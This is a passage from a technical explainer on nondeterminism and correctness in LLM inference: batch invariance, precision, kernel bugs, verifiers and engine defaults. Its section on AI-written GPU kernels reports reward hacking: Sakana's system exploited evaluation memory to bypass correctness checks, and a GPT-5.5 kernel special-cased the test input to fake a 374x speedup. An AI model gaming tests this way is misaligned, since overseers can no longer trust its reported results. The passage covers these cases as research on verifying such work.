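How often this happens depends on how often the top two tokens are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions in the output of three models. About 1% of the gaps were below 0.1, so the leading token was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. About 0.01% were below 0.001.

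Small chances per token add up over a long answer. If each token has a probability *p* of flipping, the probability that an answer of *L* tokens contains at least one flip is

$$P(\text{different answer})=1-(1-p)^L$$

With *p* = 0.05%, the chance of divergence is about 10% for 200 tokens, 63% for 2,000 and more than 99.9% for 20,000. The formula works fairly well, although it wrongly assumes that all tokens are equally likely to diverge. Cooper and colleagues estimated *p* from the gaps and the measured rounding differences, and their median prediction was 1.5 times the observed divergence.

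In BF16, moving a model between three types of Nvidia GPU changed 31% to 100% of its greedy answers, depending on the model and the task. On a single type of GPU, up to 25% of answers changed when different requests shared the batch. The Llama 3.2 chat template also caused differences in these tests that looked just like rounding effects. It inserts today's date into the prompt, so runs on either side of midnight gave different answers until Cooper and colleagues held the date constant.

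Once two runs of the same request differ by a token, their texts rarely realign. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then alongside other traffic. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but almost no tokens matched after the first difference. Many such differences affect only wording, but when Qi and colleagues varied the batch for 188 requests that required a function call, two of the calls changed.

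### Batch size or thread timing

Yuan and colleagues attribute this variation to thread timing, which is a common explanation. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if it adds their results as they arrive, the order is different each time. The Thinking Machines post quotes Yuan and colleagues' explanation and argues that it misses the main cause.

Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives results that are identical to the last bit. Adding numbers in the order they arrive requires an atomic add, which the kernels that run a language model normally don't use. They either give each sum to one processor or combine partial sums in a fixed order. An engine that receives the same set of requests will therefore produce exactly the same outputs. But a user controls only one of those requests. The others determine the batch size, and how a kernel divides up a sum depends on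 that size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how batch size can change summation order, using a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a GPU with two processors. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it to keep both processors busy and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If the batch has four rows, each processor can take whole rows, and the kernel computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. Both orders are correct, but rounding can make their results differ.

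The batch also influences which kernel the engine picks. According to *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the amount of data in the batch determines how several GPUs combine their partial results. The cache has an effect too, because the engine groups the keys differently when it processes 100 tokens of a text as a prompt and generates the next 50 than when it processes all 150 at once.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. This is one prompt on one model, but it is strong evidence that changes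 in batch size caused the variation, because differences caused by random thread timing would have persisted after the change of kernels.

Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 school maths problems of the GSM8K benchmark on SGLang, another open-source engine, at three levels of server load, changing nothing else. The response text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and 484 for Llama 3.1 70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16 respectively. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A benchmark average can therefore be stable even when many individual responses change.

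Qi and colleagues found an exception to the batch-size argument. On an H100 GPU, Qwen3-8B gave different answers to the same prompt even when it was the only request, so processing requests one at a time does not guarantee repeatable results. The variation disappeared when they turned off the attention kernel from cuDNN, an Nvidia library, but they did not establish what happens inside that kernel.

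### How batch-invariant kernels work

Most steps in a language model treat each number separately, so the batch cannot affect them. The Thinking Machines post identifies three operations that add up many numbers and need a fixed order of addition: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalisation divides each token's vector by a measure of its average size, which requires a sum over the whole vector. The batch-invariant kernel always assigns each vector to a single processor, so some processors are idle when the batch is small. An ordinary kernel would split the vectors across the idle processors, which would change the order of the additions.

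For matrix multiplication, a kernel divides the output into tiles and assigns each to a processor. If there are too few tiles, fast kernels also split the sum for each tile (split-K). They may also use different hardware instructions for small batches, and these can add numbers in a different order internally. The batch-invariant version uses the same tile size and instruction for every batch. In the Thinking Machines tests, it was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss of speed on one large multiplication in Llama 3.1 8B, because the standard library uses newer hardware features that the replacement kernel doesn't.

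Attention is harder because the sum runs over all earlier tokens, and the engine may have already cached some of them. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens cached and 48 new. They fill five blocks if the kernel processes the two groups separately (three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones), but four if it processes them together. The solution is to write the new keys and values into the cache first, so that the kernel always processes one continuous sequence.

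Long sequences also have to be split between processors, or attention becomes very slow. Ordinary kernels divide the sequence evenly into a number of pieces that depends on the batch, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 in one batch and two of 500 in another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each piece. If that size is 256 tokens, a 1,000-token sequence always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

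LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two further changes. SGLang used to cut a long prompt wherever the current chunk was full, which depended on the other prompts in the chunk. In deterministic mode, it cuts only at multiples of the fixed piece size. For temperatures above zero, it computes the random numbers from a seed the user supplies with the request, so the same request and seed always give the same sample.

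### What batch invariance costs

Both vLLM and SGLang now offer batch invariance as an option that is off by default. The measured slowdown depends heavily on the model and the traffic:

| Measured by | Engine | Model and hardware | Time relative to normal mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | vLLM | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.6× |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.34× on average |
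| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang | Llama 3.1 8B, one GPU | 1.39–1.49× |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang | Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.1 70B, four GPUs | 1.59–6.34× |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM | Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.1 70B, four GPUs | 2.83–10.3× |

The 2025 rows give total running times, the third row the median time to complete a request, and the last two the time per generated token. For a small model on one GPU, the measured slowdown ranges from about 35% to 60%. The largest ratios come from larger models under heavy load, when requests arrived faster than the slower mode could handle them and the queue kept growing. On two workloads without growing queues, the built-in modes still took more than twice as long per token as Xin and colleagues' own system.

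Deterministic inference also slows responses for users who did not request it. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang, which generated 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one request needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to run the whole batch with the slower kernels, and total throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

Because of this slowdown, researchers have looked for ways to get repeatable answers from fast kernels. Most kernels treat every row the same way as long as the batch shape stays fixed. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone and pads every decode batch to a fixed size. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. BlockLock gives protected requests a fixed position and width inside a shared batch. In its main mode, this added less than 1%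 to the latency of ordinary PyTorch batching, but the guarantee holds only for one chosen batch size. LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in fixed-size groups and rolls back if any differ, which mainly slows the requests that need determinism.

Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects the choice between them. Llama 3.1 70B has six such values. After tuning for the expected traffic, Xin and colleagues measured 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. Tuning for the wrong traffic caused much larger slowdowns, with one mismatch taking 4.17 times as long. The measurements for all four systems come from their own designers, and an operator's traffic may be less favourable.

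Batch invariance has several limits. *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's guide to its own mode, still describes the feature as beta and lists the models on which the developers have checked it. Xin and colleagues found that in SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded samples changed whenever a request with different sampling settings joined the batch. Some FP8 setups compute one scale for the whole batch, so a large value in one user's request can make the rounding coarser for the other requests in the batch. A fixed order of addition does not prevent this.

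The guarantee also covers only one combination of engine version, GPU type and number of GPUs. It doesn't make two engines produce the same output. Pape and colleagues ran one request at a time and still found their large differences between engines.

### Higher precision and LayerCast

Instead of fixing the order, an operator can make the rounding errors smaller. Yuan and colleagues, whose paper later appeared under the title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tested how much this helps. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024 and the 500 of MATH500:

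| Test and number format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME, FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, which gives a flip more chances to occur. On a test with 30 problems, the 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, more than 90% of the same model's answers diverged in BF16, but accuracy varied by only about one point. In FP32, 2.2% diverged.

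Yuan and colleagues report that running everything in FP32 doubles memory use and time. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights of the large matrix multiplications in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before the GPU uses them, so all the arithmetic is done in FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

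Cooper and colleagues point out that LayerCast saves storage but not time, because the GPU still has to read a full FP32 copy of each layer's weights for every token. LayerCast also leaves the order of addition to Nvidia's library, which uses different kernels on different GPUs. In their tests, up to 0.51% of LayerCast's answers still differed between GPU types. Near-ties become rarer roughly in proportion to the size of the gap, so ten times the precision reduces flips to about a tenth but doesn't eliminate them.

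Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, keeps the FP32 arithmetic and also fixes the summation order. It converts the weights inside the kernel and avoids the GPU's matrix units, whose internal rounding differs between generations. Its matrix multiplications gave bit-identical results on all three types of GPU, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. One answer still differed in one of the 12 combinations of model and task, and they traced the difference to an attention kernel they had not replaced.

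### Batching and refusals

Unlike the experiments above, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured refusals. Its first study ran three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature zero and compared each prompt's results across batch sizes from 1 to 32. Some prompts tested safety, including refusals of harmful requests, and others tested knowledge and reasoning. Under automatic scoring, 0.51% of the safety results changed, compared with 0.14% of the others, which made batching look like a specific threat to safety.

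Kadadekar then read 63 of the flagged cases and judged that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the scoring program had misclassified one of the refusals. Correcting for this lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%. The correction relies on one person's judgement, but the explanation for the false alarms is plausible because batching changes the wording of answers far more often than their substance.

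A larger study of 15 models found that batching did not generally make them less safe. Safety results changed 0.94 times as often as other results, and among the changes in refusal, 159 went from answering to refusing and 81 from refusing to answering. Rates of change ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. These counts come from automatic scoring without the manual check, so the true rates are probably lower. The best predictor of a model's rate was how often batching changed its text, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is inevitable, since a result cannot change unless the text does, but the measure is still an easy way to decide which models need closer testing.

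Kadadekar also tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters, and found no overall effect. The test could have missed effects smaller than 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm from the logs that requests shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 answers that changed, 28 became unsafe, an imbalance that deserves a larger test.

The clearest evidence about the mechanism comes from Kadadekar, who took 55 cases whose scores had changed before and reran them on vLLM. In normal mode 22 changed again, and in batch-invariant mode none did. This shows that the batch-dependent kernels caused the changes on this engine and GPU. The 22 out of 55 doesn't measure how common the problem is, because the cases were selected for being unstable.

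A rate of 0.16% is very small compared with the losses of 12 to 68 points that Kadadekar found in some quantized models, and a service that samples at a higher temperature already gives varying answers to the same prompt. The tests covered small models that mostly answer straight away, which is the main gap in the evidence. Rounding has many more chances to affect the decision when a model reasons for thousands of tokens before deciding whether to refuse, and none of these studies measured that effect.

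### When the training code and the engine disagree

In reinforcement learning, rounding differences can affect the model's weights. The model generates answers, a program scores them, and the training code makes the tokens of good answers more likely. The standard method assumes that the answers come from exactly the model that the training code is updating. But the training code and the engine that generates the answers assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Xin and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 47.7% of the token probabilities matched exactly, depending on the training step.

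This can make training fail. In one reported run, the average reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in BF16 fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. The model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%.

One remedy is to correct for the mismatch. The training code multiplies each token's contribution by a weight,

$$w_t=\frac{P(y_t\mid W,\,h_t,\,S_{\text{train}})}{P(y_t\mid W,\,h_t,\,S_{\text{infer}})}$$

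If the engine gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the training code gives it 0.45, the correction multiplies the token's weight by 0.9. Thinking Machines Lab compared this correction with two alternatives on maths problems. Without any correction, the reward collapsed around step 318. With the correction, training went smoothly, although the two sets of probabilities still differed. Training also went smoothly without the correction when batch-invariant kernels made the engine and the training code agree bit for bit.

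Deterministic generation alone does not make the inference engine and the training code agree. LMSYS combined SGLang's deterministic mode with a training framework called slime and got two runs with identical curves. That makes a training run repeatable, but the engine and the training code can still disagree in the same way each time. LMSYS left exact agreement as future work. When Xin and colleagues paired SGLang's deterministic mode with separate batch-invariant training code, between 9.9% and 63.9% of the token probabilities matched.

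Exact agreement requires both sides to use the same kernels with the same settings. Xin and colleagues used Detent to do this when they repeated the run that had collapsed. The probabilities matched throughout, the reward reached 0.843, and each token took 1.18 times as long as in the original setup. They mention that Miles (2025), VeXact (2026) and TBIK (2026) also make the two sides identical. TBIK's results stay the same even when the number of GPUs changes.

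A simpler remedy is to switch from BF16 to FP16, an idea Xin and colleagues attribute to a 2025 paper by Qi (not the Qi behind BlockLock). FP16's steps are eight times finer, which reduces the gap between the engine and the training code but doesn't eliminate it. FP16 also has a narrower range, so it can overflow where BF16 would not.

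## Wrong results from GPU kernels and compilers

The previous section described numerical drift, in which results differ but each is a valid rounding of the same exact answer. A kernel can also compute the wrong formula, which higher precision does not fix. For example, it may read the wrong element of a matrix, skip the last few numbers in a row, or add where it should subtract.

In the output, the two can look alike. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, tell them apart with a ratio:

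$$R=\frac{\lVert X_T-Y_R\rVert_2}{\lVert X_R-Y_R\rVert_2+\delta}$$

*X*_T is the output of one component in the engine under test, *X*_R is the output of the same component in a trusted reference at the same low precision, and *Y*_R is the reference's output in FP32. The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. Suppose rounding puts the reference off by 0.010. If the engine is off by 0.012, the ratio is 1.2, and rounding is a plausible explanation. If it is off by 0.5, the ratio is 50, and there is probably a defect. Ekka uses AI agents to match the components of the two programs, then looks for the first component where the ratio rises and stays high. On real faults from vLLM and SGLang, its first diagnosis was right 80% of the time, at about $30 per case. The method depends on a correct reference, because a mistake that both programs share leaves the ratio near 1.

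### Why engineers keep rewriting kernels

A language model needs only a few dozen kinds of operation, and correct kernels for all of them already exist, but programmers write new ones for speed. Programmers rewrite the same operations for each GPU generation, number format, programming language and type of workload (Vu and Tan, 2026, *Racer*). For example, vLLM and SGLang have separate fused kernels for the same normalisation step. One accepts vectors of any length, and the other is optimised for the lengths its developers expect.

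Fusing operations makes mistakes harder to find, because an engineer can no longer read each intermediate result from the GPU's main memory and compare it with a reference. The programmer of a fused kernel also has to divide work among thousands of threads, calculate memory addresses and make threads wait for each other's results.

A wrong address often causes no error message, because the GPU just reads a different number. Vu and Tan describe a case in vLLM's rotary embedding, the step that encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. The GPT-J model pairs neighbouring numbers, but vLLM used a kernel that pairs each number with one from the other half of the vector. For a vector *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and a rotation with cosine *c* and sine *s*, the first output should have been *c x*₀ − *s x*₁, but the kernel computed *c x*₀ − *s x*₂. The result had the right shape and values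 of normal size, so the next layer could use it as usual.

The text can also stay fluent when the computation is slightly wrong. Softmax turns almost any set of logits into valid probabilities, so the engine can nearly always pick a next token, and the model still predicts plausible words. Gu and colleagues give an example in which vLLM, running Google's Gemma 3, misapplied sliding-window attention, which restricts some layers to the most recent part of the text. When asked for the total cost of a sandwich order, the model in the reference software added 15 + 3 + 2 and got $29 with fees. In vLLM, it wrote 15 + 15 + 15 and got $100. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, dropped by nearly 30% with no error or warning, and developers spent months on wrong explanations.

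### Testing within a tolerance

The usual way to test a kernel is differential testing. A developer runs the new kernel and a trusted one, usually PyTorch's, on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. Requiring identical outputs would reject correct kernels that add in a different order, so the test allows a tolerance. PyTorch's standard check accepts an output *x* for a reference value *y* if

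$$|x-y|\le \text{atol}+\text{rtol}\cdot|y|$$

where atol is an absolute allowance and rtol a relative one. With both at 0.001 and a reference value of 2, the output may be off by 0.003. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, reports that benchmark designers choose these values by hand and typically make them 10 to 1,000 times larger than the kernel's measured rounding error.

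A tolerance that large can hide a wrong formula. Vu and Tan found an example in FlagGems, an open-source kernel library. One of its kernels recovers a variance *v* from the stored value *r* = 1/√(*v* + ε), where ε is a small constant. The correct formula is 1/*r*² − ε, but the kernel computes 1/*r*² + ε, which equals *v* + 2ε. If *v* is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the kernel returns 1.00002, which passes a test with a tolerance of 0.001. If *v* is also 0.00001, the result is three times the correct value and still passes.

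Developers can measure the tolerance instead of guessing it. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) runs the existing production kernels twice, recompiling them in between, and records how much the model's outputs differ. A new kernel gets the full score on a request if its output differs by no more than the 95th percentile of those differences.

### A fault that appears only at some sizes

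Many kernels process data in blocks whose size is a power of two, so a row of three numbers needs one slot of padding. For softmax, the padding must be minus infinity, because *e*^(−∞) is zero and adds nothing to the sum. One of the faulty kernels in Sarkar's study pads with 0 instead, which adds *e*⁰ = 1 to the sum.

In the earlier example with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the exponentials add up to 11.21 and the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. With the faulty padding, the sum becomes 12.21. The probabilities become 0.605, 0.223 and 0.090, which add up to 0.918 instead of 1. A row of four numbers needs no padding, so the same kernel computes its softmax correctly.

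A test at a width of 256 therefore passes, however many random inputs the developer tries. The kernel passed all 10 of Sarkar's tests at regular sizes but failed 6 of 10 at awkward sizes such as 3, 7 and 1,025. Sarkar's full method, which varies the sizes and compares against 64-bit results, caught all nine faulty kernels in the first experiment and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar planted the faults, so the results don't show how common such faults are in practice.

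Other faults appear only with very large inputs. *KernelArmor*, a system for checking kernels, rejected a kernel that stored the product of the batch size and another dimension in a signed integer, although it ran 6.4 times as fast as PyTorch. According to *KernelArmor* (2026), the product overflows at a batch size of 2²⁷, or about 134 million. No chat service would run a batch that large, but sequence lengths and ordinary batch sizes change constantly in a live service, so a kernel will eventually run on a size that nobody tested.

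Vu and Tan checked 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects and found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. They sorted the bugs by the main reason a test can miss them:

| Why a test can miss the bug | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only a rare input value triggers it | 7 | a function keeps an input of exactly 0.5 that it should set to zero |
| The result depends on something the test never varies | 11 | a sum starts from whatever number was already in memory |
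| The damage is outside the output that the test compares | 6 | a kernel writes 4,096 results into space for 64 |
| The error is smaller than the tolerance | 6 | the variance formula in FlagGems |
| Other, mostly gaps in test coverage | 52 | the wrong pairs in rotary embedding |

They estimate that even testing every possible input, at a size that triggers the bug, would catch only 47 of the 82 bugs. Stray writes like the one in the third row can also be security vulnerabilities. FlagGems had 25 of the bugs and vLLM had two, both already known. At the time of writing, maintainers or outside contributors had confirmed 41 of the 76 new bugs.

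### Bugs in engines and compilers

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs that users had reported in five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp, up to December 2024. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, did the same for PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile. Compilers had a larger share of wrong-output bugs:

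| Sample | Source | Share that gave wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 929 bugs in five inference engines | Liu and colleagues | 13% |
| the 664 of these that occurred while running or serving a model | Liu and colleagues | 18% |
| 138 high-priority reports about torch.compile | Li and colleagues | 41.3% |
| 575 bugs in older deep-learning compilers | earlier study quoted by Li and colleagues | 26.3% |

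Crashes made up 65% of the engine bugs, but people report what they notice, so these counts probably understate silent errors. Of 102 bugs that affected the generated text, Liu and colleagues recognised 36% by garbled characters, 20% by meaningless sentences and 13% by endless repetition, all of which a reader would notice. The most common root cause, with 184 cases, was mistakes in implementing an algorithm, including in kernels.

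Gu and colleagues studied only silent errors, using 70 resolved reports from vLLM and SGLang. They traced 30.6% of the causes to the engine's own logic, 25.5% to the code or settings for a particular model, 24.5% to kernels and 19.4% to numerical precision. The precision cases looked like errors but were numerical drift, with no programming mistake. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of reports, was a lower benchmark score. In about half the cases, developers had to compare the engine with another one to find the cause.

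Li and colleagues examined 116 confirmed wrong-output bugs in torch.compile. The largest group of related bugs, 21.6%, involved operations that overwrite numbers in memory instead of making a copy. If two variables share that memory, both should change, but the compiler failed to track the sharing. Another torch.compile bug kept the language model OLMo from converging in training. Five existing tools for generating compiler tests together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in the researchers' benchmark. Li and colleagues' own tool, which modifies PyTorch's existing tests to imitate known triggers, found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed. Compilers for other chips have similar faults, and one in the compiler for Google's TPU chips contributed to the 2025 Claude bug mentioned earlier.

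None of these three studies measured refusals. A fault that lowers a model's score on a common-sense test by 30% could plausibly change what it refuses, but the bug reports don't show how often that happens or whether the model then refuses more or less.

### Kernels written by AI

AI systems now write some of these kernels. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, though that figure covers all code, not just kernels. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (September 2026) described a system of agents that writes and validates inference kernels. Together AI launched a similar product in November. According to *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026), an engineer must approve every change before it reaches production.

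Most research on the subject starts from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 PyTorch programs for which a model has to write faster kernels. The main measure is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and exceeds a chosen speedup. A kernel counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's within a tolerance on five random inputs of one shape. This gives a model rewarded for speed an incentive to exploit the test.

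In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that it said made PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders could not reproduce the speedups. One of them noticed that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana AI then confirmed that the exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In its statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks.

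Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI (2025) later measured how much those flaws matter in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, or 1.49 times without the exploitable tasks. They also cite the evaluation organisation METR, which had counted about 40 problematic tasks in KernelBench. Some had outputs so small that rounding errors could dominate them, and others gave nearly the same output for every input.

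Models still found such shortcuts in 2026. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel recognised the test's input shape and returned the input unchanged, which passed because KernelBench's random inputs are never negative. The reported speedup was 374 times. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. Shortcuts of this kind affected 11.6% of the problems.

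With these tests and a faster PyTorch baseline, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of that drop came from the faster baseline, not from incorrect kernels. GPT-5.5 still produced at least one correct kernel in five attempts on 96% to 99% of the tasks, depending on difficulty. All seven models date from May 2026 or earlier and wrote their kernels without feedback from tests.

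*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shrestha, 2026) reports that, of 2,638 AI-written kernels that a public system had accepted as correct, 62.1% failed at least one of twelve stricter checks, and 39.5% had errors that no choice of tolerance would make acceptable. Some returned a finite number where the correct answer was infinite or undefined, and others gave different results from run to run. All the kernels came from one system, so the rates may not hold for others.

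The two studies also disagree about what a correct kernel is. Shrestha counts a kernel as faulty if it breaks when the input shape changes. Zhang and colleagues keep the shape fixed because writing a kernel for one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. In a deployed model, a specialised kernel is safe if the engine checks the shape before calling it and has another kernel for other shapes.

Kernels that pass tests on their own can still fail inside a model. Oliaro and colleagues had five AI agents write kernels for components of real models, then installed the fastest correct ones in the complete models. Only 20% of the resulting sets of kernels ran correctly without changes, and speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times shrank to at most 1.25 times. Among kernels for whole layers, 37% broke once the same agent's smaller kernels were also in use. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*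 (2026), 365 of 683 failed kernels did not compile, but most of the rest failed silently.

### Proving that two kernels compute the same thing

Even when a kernel passes a strict test, its correctness on untried inputs is still an assumption, as *LARK* (2026) points out. Equivalence checking removes part of that assumption. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presented Volta, the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels, and Vu and Tan's Racer extends the idea to many more production kernels.

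Racer replaces every input number with a symbol and runs the kernel one instruction at a time, so each output becomes a formula. It does the same with a reference kernel and subtracts one formula from the other. If one kernel computes (*x* + *y*)² and the other *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*², the difference simplifies to zero, so the two agree for every *x* and *y*. For the rotary embedding bug, the difference is *s*(*x*₁ − *x*₂). Setting *s* and *x*₁ to 1 and *x*₂ to 0 gives 1, which proves that the kernels differ.

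The formulas use exact arithmetic, so the order of addition makes no difference and the check needs no tolerance. That is why it catches the FlagGems variance error. But exact arithmetic also prevents the check from detecting precision errors. A kernel that adds in FP16 where it should use FP32 has the same formula as a correct one, so developers still need numerical tests.

Racer proved 1,698 of the 2,408 kernels equivalent to their references in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in them. It could not run 499 kernels (20.7%), in some cases because their memory addresses depended on the input data. Each proof covers only one set of shapes and launch settings. The faulty softmax kernel would pass at a width of 256 and fail at 3, as in an ordinary test, so someone still has to choose the right sizes. The proofs apply to PTX, an intermediate language that Nvidia's software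 translates again before the GPU runs it. They also assume that the references are right, and AI agents drafted some of the references in this study.

Vu and Tan report that Volta detects only 9 of their 82 bugs. That comparison favours Racer, because Racer helped to find those bugs.

The verifier KernelArmor checks only that a kernel stays within its memory and that its threads don't interfere with each other. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly improved kernels without seeing KernelArmor's results, and only 12 of 77 runs ended with a kernel that KernelArmor could verify. The other 65 kernels were not necessarily faulty, since a verifier can fail to verify correct code. *RESOLVE* (2026) combines proofs with tests that check whether results change from run to run. These tests found four unreported issues, at least two of them clear bugs, in production "mega-kernels", which fuse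 large parts of a model into one program.

### Chips that miscalculate

Correct software can also give wrong results if the chip is faulty. When a processor computes a wrong number and the hardware doesn't report it, engineers call this silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists manufacturing defects, ageing circuits and aggressive voltage settings among the causes. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), silent data corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3, and Google reported an event every week or two while training Gemini. These figures come from training runs on thousands of chips and don't measure how often users of a deployed model get a corrupted answer. A faulty kernel produces the same symptom, but repeating the computation on another chip helps distinguish the two, because a kernel with a wrong formula makes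 the same mistake on every chip.

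## Serving engines: hidden defaults and prompt templates

An engine can change a model's answers even when every kernel computes the right formula. It determines which tokens the model receives, and its sampling code can alter the logits before picking the next token. Many of these choices are defaults that users never see. Pape and colleagues measured how much the choice of engine matters and traced the largest differences to two such defaults.

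### Same weights, different scores

They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. Every run used 16-bit weights, greedy decoding, one request at a time and a single H100 GPU, and each score is an average over twelve random seeds. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest score among the six programs, in percentage points:

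| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | GPQA (science) | SimpleQA (facts) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The GPQA test has only 198 questions, so a four-point gap is about eight questions. The 16.6-point gap on GSM8K is much harder to attribute to chance. The DeepSeek model scored 78.5% in the reference library and 61.9% in Ollama, and its answers differed on more than 360 of the 1,319 problems. On GPQA, its answers were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama.

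No engine was consistently best. The reference library had the best average rank but was the sole winner in only 7 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The models ranked mostly the same across engines because their scores were far apart. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where the DeepSeek model scored half a point higher than Qwen3 4B. With the reference library, it scored 2.5 points lower.

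The differences persisted when Pape and colleagues used L40 GPUs, where the largest gap was 17.2 points. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 left the gaps nearly unchanged.

### The start token and the repetition penalty

For many models, a text should begin with exactly one special start token. Pape and colleagues applied each model's chat template themselves, so their prompts already contained this token where the model needed it. Ollama added a second one, even when they used its option to send a prompt unchanged. LMDeploy also added a second start token for the DeepSeek model.

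Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes recently used tokens less likely. The usual rule changes the logit *z* of every such token to

$$z'=\begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z>0\\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z\le 0\end{cases}$$

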